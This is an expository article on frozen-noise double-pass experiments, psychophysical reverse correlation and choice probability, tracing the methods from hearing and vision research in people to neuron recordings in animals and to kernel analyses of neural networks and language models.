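# Frozen noise and psychophysical reverse correlation in neural networks

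## Noisy stimuli, choices and the two questions they answer

Psychophysics is the study of how judgments depend on physical stimuli, and random noise is one of its standard tools. The experimenter adds noise to a picture or a sound, asks for a decision about it, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of trials, recording the exact noise and the answer each time. In a frozen-noise experiment, the experimenter presents the same noise more than once and checks whether the answers repeat. In psychophysical reverse correlation, the experimenter uses the answers and the recorded noise to find which parts of the stimulus pushed the decision one way or the other. Both methods were developed in studies of people listening for faint tones. Neither requires knowing how the observer works internally, so researchers can apply them to artificial neural networks with little change. "Observer" here therefore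 means a person, an animal or a network.

### A single trial

Suppose a screen shows a grey square in which a computer has given every pixel a random brightness. On half of the trials the computer also adds a faint patch of stripes, and the observer has to say whether the stripes are there. The random brightnesses are the external noise. The computer generated them, so the experimenter knows the value of every pixel on every trial.

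Signal detection theory supplies the usual model of what the observer does with this square. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, sets it out for exactly this kind of task. The stimulus is a list of pixel values, $g = s + n$, where $s$ is either the blank square $s_0$ or the target $s_1$, and $n$ is the noise. The model observer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

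$$x = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_m g_m$$

The sum $x$ is the decision variable, which measures how much the square looks like it contains the target. The weights $w$ form the observer's template. The observer answers yes if $x$ exceeds a fixed value, called the criterion, and no otherwise. On some blank trials, the noise by chance resembles the template enough to push $x$ above the criterion, so the observer reports seeing stripes.

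The simplest score for such an experiment is percent correct, but it mixes how well the observer can tell the two kinds of trial apart with how willing the observer is to say yes. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures the first separately from the second. It is the distance between the average decision variable with the target and the average without it, in units of the decision variable's standard deviation. Experimenters compute it from the hit rate (yes when the target is there) and the false-alarm rate (yes when it is not) as $d' = Z(\text{hits}) - Z(\text{false alarms})$, where $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

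Ahumada and his colleague Bettina Beard tested one observer, who looked for a patch of broad stripes in noise across 5,900 trials. The hit rate was 75.8 percent and the false-alarm rate 24.2 percent, which gives about 76 percent correct and a d′ of 1.40. If the observer had become more cautious and raised the criterion until false alarms fell to 5 percent, hits would have dropped to about 40 percent and percent correct to 68, but d′ would have stayed at 1.40.

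So far the model is a machine: the same square always produces the same $x$ and the same answer. People are less regular. To allow for this, Ahumada lets the criterion wobble at random from trial to trial, and he points out that adding the wobble to the decision variable would come to the same thing. This is internal noise, and its size σ is a standard deviation in units of the one that the external noise causes. An observer whose sensitivity would be $d'_0$ without internal noise has a measured sensitivity of

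$$d' = \frac{d'_0}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

When σ = 1, the stimulus and the observer's internal noise each contribute half of the variance in the decision variable, and d′ falls to about 71 percent of its value without internal noise.

A forward pass is one run of a neural network's calculation, layer by layer, from an input to an output. The output is a set of logits, raw scores with one for each possible answer, which a fixed formula converts into probabilities. When there are two answers, the first answer's logit minus the second's, Δ, serves as the decision variable. Zero is the natural criterion because the first answer has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which is above one half whenever Δ is positive. The experimenter can usually read Δ directly from the network, whereas a person's decision variable is a construct that psychologists infer from many yes-or-no responses.

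### Two questions

An observer may get one trial right and another wrong even when both contain the same stripes at the same faintness. The noise differs between the trials and may have hidden the stripes on one of them. Or the observer may be inconsistent, and would have answered differently even to the same square. Ahumada and Beard found such inconsistency when they showed their observer every square twice. For 417 of the 1,477 squares without stripes, the observer said yes one time and no the other.

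The other question is about the observer's template, meaning which parts of the stimulus drive the answer. An observer could be using the whole patch of stripes, one edge of it, or a region of the screen where the stripes never appear.

Scores alone cannot settle either question, because a poor score may have either cause. This follows from the model. The best possible observer of these squares has no internal noise and uses the difference between target and blank as its template, and its d′ would have been 3.20. Psychologists call the squared ratio of the two sensitivities the observer's efficiency. Here it was (1.40/3.20)², or 0.19. In Ahumada's model efficiency has two ingredients:

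$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\rho^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the observer's template and the ideal one. An observer with a perfect template and internal noise twice as large as the external kind (σ ≈ 2.05) would have an efficiency of 0.19. So would an observer with no internal noise at all and a template that correlates only 0.44 with the ideal. These are very different creatures, and on percent correct or d′ they are indistinguishable.

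Repeating the noise breaks the tie, since only internal noise can make an observer answer the same square in two ways. From how often the paired answers matched, Ahumada estimated that the external noise accounted for 39 percent of the variance in the decision variable on trials without stripes and 56 percent on trials with them. A perfect template would have required 19 percent. The observer was thus a good deal less noisy than the score suggested and was losing information in some other way, by using the wrong weights or by doing something that no single set of weights can describe. (The gap between 39 and 56 percent points towards the latter, because a linear observer with constant internal noise should give the same figure on both kinds of trial.)

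The experimenter relates the noise to the choices to find out which parts of the stimulus the observer was using. If the observer said yes more often to squares that happened to be bright at some spot than to squares that were dark there, that spot has positive weight. Doing this for every pixel gives an estimate of the observer's template, called a psychophysical kernel. A kernel over the pixels of an image is usually called a classification image, and one over moments in time or positions in a sequence is called an integration kernel.

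Estimating a kernel requires only fresh noise, a new random sample on every trial, provided that the experimenter stores each sample, whereas measuring consistency requires frozen noise, a fixed sample presented more than once. Hearing researchers often call frozen noise "reproducible" noise. Davidson uses the term in a dissertation on detecting low tones, which combined prerecorded noise with multiple regression to work out which features of the sound individual listeners relied on. Engineers also inject noise into networks during training, for instance by switching off a random selection of units at each step, so that the trained network does not depend too heavily on any one unit. This noise normally stops when training ends and plays no part in either method, although a network run with it still switched on would have internal noise in the full sense.

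### From tape recorders to networks

Frozen noise became practical when psychologists could record it on tape. David Green's 1964 paper on the consistency of auditory detection judgments is the usual starting point, though John Swets and colleagues had already played recorded stimuli to listeners more than once in 1959. Ahumada's doctoral thesis, *Detection of Tones Masked by Noise* (1967), summarizes both studies. Swets and colleagues looked at how much listeners improved when they heard the same signal several times, and Green at how consistently they judged the same stimulus. Both found that the variance of the criterion was about equal to the variance caused by the stimulus, a σ of roughly 1. Many hearing studies of the time had estimated how sharply the ear filters sound by finding the filter that would perform as well as a human listener, assuming that the listener was perfectly consistent.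 Ahumada concluded that those estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two if half of the variability came from inside the listener.

The thesis is also an early landmark for the second method, though by Ahumada's own account it followed a failed attempt. In 1965 he recorded an ordinary tone-in-noise experiment and searched the recordings for what had triggered the listeners' answers, but the tones were so faint relative to the noise that he couldn't find even them. His final experiment was much simpler. It used 60 usable bursts of noise, each a tenth of a second long, 33 of them with a 500 Hz tone mixed in. Four listeners, including Ahumada, judged each burst five times. He then passed the same bursts through simulated filters of eight different widths and checked which filter's output best tracked the number of times the listeners had said yes.

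Others had made such comparisons before, the first in 1956 with a single filter. Ahumada tried eight filter widths and found that listeners' answers followed the output of very narrow filters (10 to 41 Hz) for bursts that contained the tone, but wider ones (81 to 303 Hz) for bursts of noise alone. A single filter could not produce this difference, which contradicted the standard models of the task. Sixty stimuli is a small sample for rejecting those models, but Ahumada and Jeffrey Lovell got a similar result in 1971 with sounds that a computer had built from separate frequency components. They regressed the listeners' ratings on the energy in each component, so their weights are effectively kernels. The weights differed between tone and no-tone trials, and many were negative, so energy at some frequencies made listeners less inclined to report a tone. A 1975 study extended the analysis to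 time as well as frequency.

These experiments used both methods. Ahumada replayed the noise because averaging over repeated answers reduced the effect of the listeners' internal noise, which made the relation between sound and judgment clearer and improved the kernel. The same data could also provide an estimate of σ.

The technique reached vision research two decades later, in 1996, when Ahumada presented a classification image for vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two line segments are level with each other. He served as the observer himself for 1,600 trials. The left segment never moved, so an ideal observer would use only the right one, but Ahumada's image had significant weights on both sides. This showed that he had been comparing the two segments, which a percentage of correct answers could not have revealed. He thought he did so probably because he could not be certain of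 their exact position on the screen. The technique spread quickly through vision research and was in wide use there by the time of Murray's review, *Classification images* (2011). It was used much less in hearing research, where it began, as *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (2013) notes.

The first step towards applying reverse correlation to computer vision still used people as the observers. Vondrick and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, drew random points from a feature space used in recognition software, collected human judgments of them, and recovered a template in which a car is visible, although none of the stimuli contained one. They wanted to give human biases to machines. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) then made the network the observer in a face identification task, and randomly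 varied the shape and texture of three-dimensional faces instead of using pixel noise. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, returned to pixel noise and fed a million images of it to a small network trained to read handwritten digits. They averaged the images it assigned to each digit, and for most digits the average was recognizable. In the same year Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, took up the other half of the psychophysical tradition by comparing a network's sensitivity with that of an ideal observer.

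Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, later applied the method to seven language models. They showed each model a string of letters, one letter at a time, and asked which of two target letters had occurred more often. The random order of the letters serves as the noise, and the difference between the model's scores for the two target letters is the decision variable. Regressing that difference on the letters gives an integration kernel, with one weight for each position in the string.

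In 1967 Ahumada noted that the detector models theorists compared with his listeners, unlike the listeners, always gave the same response to the same stimulus. A trained network whose output is fully determined by its input does the same. Its σ is zero and its paired answers always match, so all of the variation in its choices is stimulus-locked. This makes the answer to the first question trivial, whereas Green needed a tape recorder and many hours of listening to answer it for people. It is also a large advantage for the second question, since the experimenter can run a million trials and relate the noise to the logit difference instead of a yes or no. A kernel may fail to predict a person's choice because of internal noise, but if it fails to predict a deterministic network's choice, the network has used the stimulus in some way that the kernel does not capture.

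## Showing the same noise twice: the double-pass method

A double pass begins as an ordinary noise experiment, in which the computer stores every stimulus and answer. The experimenter then presents the stored stimuli again, usually in a new order and without telling the observer, and records a second set of answers. Agreement is the fraction of stimuli that got the same answer both times. A fitted model converts the agreement and the percentage of correct answers into an estimate of σ.

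The gap between the passes can be short or long. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri (2018) had people look for a bright or dark bar among bars of random brightness. Each block had 50 trials, and the last 25 repeated the first 25 in shuffled order. With such a short gap, people might recognise a stimulus and repeat their earlier answer, which would make them look less noisy than they are. But noise samples are hard to tell apart, and Neri's observers did not notice the repeats in earlier experiments of this design.

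Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, used data in which several weeks and more than 20,000 other decisions separated the passes for most participants. Memory can hardly affect the second pass after that, but people may have changed in the meantime. In a hearing study by Shub and colleagues, listeners' internal noise in comparing the pitch of tones fell from 4.52 to 2.93 Hz over four sessions of practice. A participant's decision criterion can also drift between passes, which changes some answers, and the model counts these changes as internal noise.

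### From agreement to internal noise

The model splits the decision variable into a part that repeats and a part that does not. For the same stimulus on the two passes,

$$D_1 = V + W_1, \qquad D_2 = V + W_2$$

The stimulus determines V, so V is the same on both passes. W is internal noise, independent of V and independent between passes. Its standard deviation is σ, in units of V's standard deviation across stimuli.

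Only V links the two passes, so the covariance of $D_1$ and $D_2$ is the variance of V, which is 1. Each decision variable has a variance of $1+\sigma^2$. The correlation between passes is therefore

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

This is also the share of the variance that is stimulus-locked.

The experimenter doesn't see $D_1$ and $D_2$, only which side of the criterion they fell on. The simplest case is an observer with no bias and no net signal in the stimulus, so that both variables are normally distributed around the criterion. Rescale them to a standard deviation of 1 and write the second as $D_2 = rD_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where U is a normal variable independent of $D_1$. Now plot every stimulus as a point with coordinates $D_1$ and U. The cloud of points is round, so all directions from its centre are equally likely. One line through the centre separates yes from no on the first pass,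 and another does so on the second pass. The angle between the lines is arccos r. The answers differ only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up a fraction arccos(r)/π of the circle. What remains is the agreement:

$$A = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)$$

When σ = 0, the arcsine is π/2 and the agreement is 1.00. When σ = 1, the correlation is 0.50, its arcsine is π/6, and the agreement is 0.67. When σ = 1.35, the correlation is 0.35 and the agreement is about 0.62. As σ grows, the agreement approaches 0.50, the level expected by chance.

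### Why percent correct has to be fitted too

Most experiments contain a signal, which makes answers match even if the noise has no influence on them. If an observer is right 75 percent of the time and the errors are purely internal, the two answers are independent. Both are right on 56.25 percent of trials and both are wrong on 6.25 percent, so they agree on 62.5 percent, slightly more than the figure for σ = 1.35 without a signal. The table gives the model's predicted agreement with and without a signal.

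| σ | Correlation between passes | Agreement, no signal | Agreement at 75 percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

An agreement of 0.67 thus means σ = 1 in one experiment and σ = 2 in the other.

Response bias has the same effect. Someone who says yes on 90 percent of trials, whatever is on the screen, will give the same answer twice 82 percent of the time. Ahumada and Beard's observer answered 72 percent of the blank squares the same way twice, but said no to about three quarters of them, so independent answers would already have matched on 63 percent. Accounting for this bias gives the stimulus-locked share of 39 percent that Ahumada reported, and a σ of about 1.25. The formula for an unbiased observer would give a share of 63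 percent and a σ of about 0.76.

To allow for signals and biases, the model gives the decision variable an average distance μ from the criterion. For a stimulus that contributes v, the chance of a positive answer is the same on both passes:

$$p(v) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + v}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. Once v is fixed, the two answers are independent, so they match with probability $p(v)^2 + (1-p(v))^2$. Averaging this over all values of v gives the predicted agreement, and the predicted proportion of positive answers is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. In a task with two alternatives and no bias, a "positive" answer can simply mean a correct one. There are then two measurements, percent correct and agreement, and two unknowns, μ and σ. The experimenter searches for the pair of values that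 comes closest to reproducing both measurements.

V can be any function of the stimulus, linear or not, so the method needs no theory of how the observer computes it. The model assumes more about W, namely that it is normally distributed, is added to the decision variable at the end, and has a size that does not depend on V. Neri tried another plausible distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the estimates changed by less than a realistic experiment could detect. For Neri, the assumption that noise is added at the end requires only that all the observer's noise sources, wherever they arise, together act like one sizeable source there.

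The randomness could also come from the way a person chooses. In probability matching, someone who thinks an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right gives it 70 percent of the time instead of every time. Two such answers match only 58 percent of the time, even if the person's evidence is the same both times. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out that the standard analysis would give such an observer a very high σ when the signal was weak and a lower one when it was strong, whereas an observer with ordinary internal noise would get the same σ throughout.

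Murray and colleagues then ran a double pass with three practised people, who judged the order in which a white and a black spot appeared in noise. The participants' answers agreed across the two passes more often than probability matching allows. The evidence against probability matching was weaker with 21 inexperienced people, so beginners may still use it.

### How noisy people are

Arthur Burgess and B. Colborne introduced the double-pass method to vision research in 1988, using a simple detection task, and estimated σ at about 0.75. At that value, the stimulus accounts for 64 percent of the variance in people's decision variable, and internal noise accounts for the rest.

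Neri's much broader 2010 survey pooled double-pass data from 20 projects with 40 participants, who detected or discriminated tones, bars, moving dots, stereoscopic surfaces and details of natural scenes. In a typical experiment, people gave the same answer on both passes for roughly three trials in four. The 419 estimates Neri retained had a mean σ of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so on average internal noise influenced decisions more than external noise did. The distribution had a long upper tail, and its geometric mean was about 1.2.

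Neri discarded every estimate below 0.2 or above 5, which removed about 11 percent of them. The table shows why very large values are unreliable. At 75 percent correct, the agreement is 63.3 percent for σ = 5 and 62.5 percent for an infinite σ, while the sampling error with 300 pairs of trials is nearly 3 percentage points. Sampling error can therefore turn a σ of 3 into an estimate of 30. The discarded estimates were based on fewer trials, about 400 on average against 570 for the others. Keeping them would have raised the mean to 1.8, so the exclusion is not why the mean is high.

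The gap between 0.75 and 1.35 comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Neri's estimates were 0.8 to 0.9 for simple, static patterns of light and dark like those Burgess and Colborne used, but averaged 1.7 for hearing and 1.9 for stereoscopic stimuli. The overall mean therefore depends on which tasks were included.

σ also depends on how strong the external noise is, though less than one might expect. If internal noise had a fixed size, the experimenter could make it negligible by turning up the noise on the screen. Burgess (1986), in *On Observer Internal Noise*, found that part of it is indeed constant but that another part, called induced noise, grows in proportion to the external noise and dominates once that noise is easy to see. Writing a for the constant part, e for the contribution of the external noise and m for the ratio of induced to external noise,

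$$\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{a}{e}\right)^2 + m^2$$

σ never drops below m, however large e becomes. Lu and Dosher (1999) report that Burgess and Colborne needed an m of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, close to their whole σ, to account for their data. One possible cause is a template that varies from trial to trial. Its weights multiply the stimulus, so jitter in them has a larger effect when the noise is stronger.

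A double pass at a single noise level cannot separate a from m. *Internal noise measures in coarse and fine motion direction discrimination tasks* (Orchard, Dakin and van Boxtel, 2022) therefore used eight levels. Participants judged the average direction of 200 moving dots, and saw 100 stimuli twice at each level. If the internal noise stays the same as the dots become more disorderly, it is constant noise. If it rises, part of it is induced.

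Internal noise also fluctuates over time. In *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026) recorded the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical brain activity that repeats about ten times a second, in six people looking for a faint striped patch in noise. Answers matched more often when both presentations of a stimulus fell in the favourable half of the wave than when at least one did not. The difference was only one or two percentage points, so treating σ as a constant introduces little error here, though strictly it is an average over quieter and noisier moments.

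An older and more common technique, the equivalent-noise method, needs no repeats. Experimenters measure the detection threshold, which is how strong a signal has to be for people to detect it, first without external noise and then with increasing amounts of it. Weak external noise barely changes the threshold. Experimenters take the noise level at which the threshold starts to rise as an estimate of internal noise, assuming that internal and external noise add in a linear system. But the threshold may also rise for other reasons, such as noise suppressing the observer's response to the signal. Baker, Meese and colleagues (2011), in *How much of noise masking derives from noise?*, reported that external noise made detection harder even when both intervals of a trial contained identical noise, which should not happen if the only problem is random variation between the intervals. They also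 found that double-pass agreement was lower than the standard model predicts.

Vilidaite and Baker (2017), in *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques*, found a similar shortfall in seven observers when the noise was strong. Pressing the wrong button, favouring one interval, or switching answers out of habit could explain it. A double pass counts much of this behaviour as internal noise, which is appropriate for measuring how repeatable decisions are but overstates sensory noise.

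### Words and photographs

A double pass works even without added noise, provided that the stimuli differ in ways that affect the decision. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and say whether it is a word. Diependaele and colleagues analysed a Dutch experiment in which 39 people each judged more than 28,000 strings in blocks of 500, and block 50 repeated block 1. Researchers who use this task usually assume that a person who correctly identifies a word has recognised it and would therefore give the same answer again.

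The two answers matched on 83 percent of trials, and σ was typically about 0.6. Agreement was 90 percent for non-words, 76 percent for words, and near 50 percent for the rarest words. Many "correct" answers to rare words must therefore have been guesses. Some mismatches may reflect drift. By block 50, participants had become 5 percent more accurate on words and 2 percent less accurate on non-words, as if they were now more inclined to answer "word".

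A σ of 0.6 depends on the choice of letter strings and the difficulty of the task, so it does not show that reading is less noisy than seeing. Here σ is measured relative to how much the strings vary in how word-like they are. A list of equally familiar words and equally odd non-words would vary less and give a larger σ, even with no change in the reader. The task was also easier than those in most noise experiments, with a d′ of about 2 instead of 1. Participants with a lower d′ had a higher σ, and extending this trend down to a d′ of 1 gives a σ in the range of Neri's survey.

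Diependaele and colleagues applied the same model to reaction times, which need no criterion because the experimenter can correlate the times on the two passes directly. They found a σ of about 1.8 and concluded that even the best model could explain only 8 percent of the variance in single reaction times. But that figure is the squared correlation between passes, which measures how well one noisy pass predicts another. In the additive model, the share of variance locked to the stimulus is the correlation itself. A σ of 1.8 puts it at about 24 percent, which is still low but three times the published limit.

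White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, used the double pass to study the variation between natural images. They cut thousands of small patches from stereo photographs with a laser-measured distance at every pixel. On each trial, an observer saw two patches, one after the other, and judged which lay farther behind the screen. No patch appeared in more than one trial of a pass, so the texture and fine depth structure varied from trial to trial as they do in real scenes. Three observers, two of whom were the authors, judged the same 5,000 trials twice.

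The correlation between passes averaged about 0.5, so σ was close to 1, and the differences between patches limited performance about as much as internal noise did. White and Burge also wanted to know the absolute size of the variance from each source, because a higher correlation can mean either more variation from the stimulus or less from the observer. They calculated the total variance of the decision variable from the discrimination threshold, which is the difference in depth at which d′ reaches 1. Multiplying this variance by r gives the part due to the stimulus, and the remainder is internal.

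Patches with a bumpier depth structure were harder to judge, but people's answers to them were more repeatable. The bumps increased the variance due to the stimulus much more than the internal variance, which means that people misjudged particular patches in the same direction each time.

White and Burge ran a second double pass with flattened patches to find out how much of this came from depth and how much from texture. They showed one eye's image to both eyes, which kept the texture but removed the variation in depth. If L is the effect of texture and B the effect of depth variation, the decision variable is L + B + W for the original patches and L + W for the flat ones. The correlation within the second experiment gives the variance of L. The correlation between answers to the original patches and answers to their flattened versions then showed that L and B hardly varied together, so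 texture and depth variation contributed almost independently to the errors.

The observers also shared many of their errors. After correction for internal noise, the correlation between two people's decision variables averaged 0.79 for the bumpier patches and between 0.53 and 0.59 in the other conditions. Their thresholds differed mainly because some observers had more internal noise than others. With only three observers, the result is tentative for people in general, but it suggests that the errors follow from something common to human depth vision.

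It is not yet clear what that is. White and Burge tested whether observers had averaged depth over a wider area than the centre of the patch, or had relied on its nearest or farthest point. Each explanation accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the answers.

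## Frozen noise in animal experiments

A double pass measures how much internal noise an observer has, but not where it comes from. The noise could arise in the eye, in the neurons that carry the evidence, or in the process that turns the evidence into a choice. In animals, experimenters can record neurons while repeating a stimulus, and see whether their activity changes between presentations and whether the choice changes with it.

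### Single cells

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. In the cortex of a living animal, the intervals between spikes are very irregular. The neurons may be noisy, or they may be responding reliably to an irregular input. A single trial looks the same either way, so the experimenter has to repeat the same input to tell which.

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) injected current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. They used drugs to block the synapses, the connections between cells, so that almost the only input to a cell was the current from their electrode. When they injected the same constant current for 0.9 seconds on each trial, the timing of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds across trials, but that of the last spike had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. They then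 added a randomly fluctuating current and replayed the same waveform 20 to 25 times. Now the spikes lined up across trials from beginning to end. In the most reliable recording from each of ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below one millisecond.

Under constant current, the intervals between spikes vary a little, and these variations add up because a late spike delays all the later ones. A fluctuating current has sharp rises that trigger a spike at about the same moment whether the previous spike was early or late. The cell's firing therefore follows the irregular input within a trial, and the pattern repeats when the same input is played again. Larger fluctuations made the patterns more reliable, and smoother ones made the spike timing less precise.

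Mainen and Sejnowski also used fresh noise to find out what triggered the spikes. They averaged the current just before each spike, which is reverse correlation with a spike in place of a choice. The average rose most steeply 5 to 10 milliseconds before the spike.

*Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons* (2003) points out that a cell may also respond differently to repeats of the same current because that current allows more than one stable pattern of spikes. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* (Toups, Fellous and colleagues, 2012) examined the conditions under which these multiple patterns appear.

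The slice experiments tested only the step from current to spikes. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared slices with living brains and concluded that this step is not noisy in the living brain either. Most of the internal noise must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the synapses that Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked.

*Temporal Precision of Spike Trains in Extrastriate Cortex of the Behaving Macaque* (Bair and Koch, 1996) found similar precision in awake monkeys by reanalysing recordings from MT, a visual area where most cells respond best to motion in a particular direction. Each time the same random dot motion recurred, a cell's firing rose and fell at the same moments, to within a few milliseconds. The firing did not vary this way when the dots moved together as a rigid pattern, which gives the cell a steady input much like the constant current in the slices.

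Neurons that fire with precise timing can still respond differently when a stimulus is repeated, and some vary much more than others. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* (2025) reports on 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats that were shown the same short natural movies repeatedly. The variability ratio, which compares single responses with the average response, was 0.31 for one example neuron and 0.87 for another. Part of the variability was correlated with the state of the surrounding cortex.

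Another 2025 study, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, used ten spoken sentences and eleven monkey calls. It measured reliability as the correlation between two responses to the same sounds, which is in effect a double pass with spikes instead of answers. The part of a response that differs between repeats is not necessarily random. Its possible causes, according to the study, include attention, feedback from other brain areas and spikes that the recording equipment missed.

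### Choice probability

If neurons' responses vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, this variation may explain why choices vary too. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) tested this with 299 MT neurons in four monkeys. On each trial, a monkey watched a cloud of dots for two seconds. Some dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. When few or no dots moved together, the monkey's choices varied between trials of the same kind.

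Suppose a neuron responds best to upward motion. The experimenter takes all trials with the same stimulus and sorts them by the animal's choice, which gives one set of spike counts for "up" and another for "down". Choice probability is the chance that a count drawn at random from the "up" set is larger than one drawn from the "down" set. It is 0.5 if the neuron's activity is unrelated to the choice and 1 if it predicts the choice perfectly.

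Frozen noise is the clean condition for measuring it. Just as the decision variable is V + W, a stimulus part plus internal noise, the neuron's spike count is S + M, where the stimulus determines S and M is the remainder. If M and W are independent of the stimulus, the covariance of the count N and the decision variable D is

$$\operatorname{cov}(N,D) = \operatorname{cov}(S,V) + \operatorname{cov}(M,W)$$

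With fresh noise, a cloud that happens to contain more upward motion makes the neuron fire more and also makes the monkey more likely to choose "up". This produces the first term, even if the neuron's own variation has nothing to do with the choice. Repeating exactly the same dots holds S and V constant, so only the second term remains. (A deterministic network has no second term, and never gives the two different choices that the measure requires.)

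In two monkeys, Britten and colleagues measured 43 cells with identical dots on every trial and 108 other cells with fresh dots on each trial. Choice probability was above chance in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. They then tested 24 cells in a third monkey under both conditions, mixing the trials at random, and again found no significant difference. Twenty-four cells are too few to rule out a small effect of the stimulus, but most of the link between the neurons' firing and the monkeys' choices clearly remained when the stimulus did not vary.

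This is compatible with Bair and Koch's finding that the exact dots control an MT cell's firing to within milliseconds, because the dots can determine when the spikes come while having little effect on how many there are in two seconds. Britten and colleagues had found earlier that fresh dots did not detectably increase the variability of the spike count. A stimulus with stronger random variation could produce a much larger first term.

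The link between firing and choice was weak. Choice probability averaged about 0.55, and the cells fired about 7 percent more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of the cells individually differed significantly from chance, partly because an estimate becomes reliable only with roughly 100 trials for each choice. The link disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field the cell responded to, and weakened when they moved at right angles to the cell's preferred axis, so a general change in alertness probably does not explain it.

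### Shared noise and the direction of cause

To see how weak a link of 0.55 is, suppose that the spike count and the decision variable are normally distributed and correlate at ρ, and that both choices are equally common. Then

$$\text{choice probability} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A value of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of 0.11, so the neuron shares only about 1 percent of its variance with the decision variable. Even this is surprisingly much if a decision draws on many cells. Suppose the decision variable is the average of n equally variable neurons, and any two of them have a correlation of c when the stimulus is the same. Each neuron's correlation with the average is

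$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

With 1,000 independent neurons, ρ is 0.03 and choice probability is 0.51. If c is 0.1, ρ rises to 0.32 and choice probability to 0.64. Averaging removes independent noise but not shared noise. One neuron's activity can therefore be informative about the choice because it reflects the activity of many others.

Many single MT neurons distinguish directions about as well as the whole monkey does, yet each neuron's activity is only weakly related to the monkey's choices. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated pools of neurons to see how both could be true. Noise shared between neurons limits how much the monkey gains from pooling, and substantial further noise at the decision stage weakens each neuron's link to the choice.

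Physiologists call the correlation c a noise correlation and usually think it impairs perception, but several experiments have found stronger noise correlations on correct trials than on errors. *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (2025) suggests this happens because shared noise can reduce the information in a group of neurons but also make their signals more consistent, so that more of the information reaches the next group. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) reports that monkeys' visual neurons became more redundant as the animals learned a task, which is compatible with redundancy being useful.

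A neuron's random variation may influence the animal's choice, but the emerging choice may also alter the neuron's activity through feedback. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, add that a common input may drive both, or that the neuron may only be connected to other neurons that affect the choice. Frozen noise cannot distinguish these possibilities, because all of them leave the neuron's activity correlated with the choice when the stimulus is constant.

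Britten and colleagues favoured the explanation that the neurons' firing influenced the choice. The difference in firing between the two choices appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas they expected feedback from a decision to build up gradually. They found no difference before the dots appeared, which they took as evidence against a prior bias. However, a bias that amplified responses to the stimulus would be hard to detect before there was much response to amplify.

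Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested the causal account more directly. They recorded 76 neurons in V2, an earlier visual area, while two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots lay nearer or farther than its surroundings. The depth of the patch changed at random on every video frame. Because the noise was new on each trial, they corrected choice probability for the stimulus's contribution. They also used the noise to estimate how strongly the stimulus at each moment of the trial affected the choice.

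Early frames affected the monkeys' choices much more than late ones. If choice probability came only from the neurons' effect on the decision, it should therefore have fallen during the trial. Instead, it levelled off after about half a second and stayed there. When a larger reward was available, the monkeys relied more on the stimulus and performed better, but choice probability was lower, which is also inconsistent with a purely causal account.

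The neurons also responded to the same depths about 16 percent more strongly, on average, when the monkey went on to make the neuron's preferred choice. The increase was multiplicative, as it is with attention, and larger than the causal account could explain. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that an expectation or an emerging decision changes how sensory neurons respond. They acknowledged that a sufficiently rich pattern of correlations among neurons might also fit the data, but in that case not all the neurons with choice probabilities would help cause the choice.

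Choice probability is a poor measure of how much a brain area contributes to a decision. Silencing MT with drugs severely impairs monkeys' judgments of motion, although the activity of its neurons is only weakly related to the choice. Silencing LIP, a parietal area whose activity follows the choice much more closely, had no measurable effect on the same kind of judgment.

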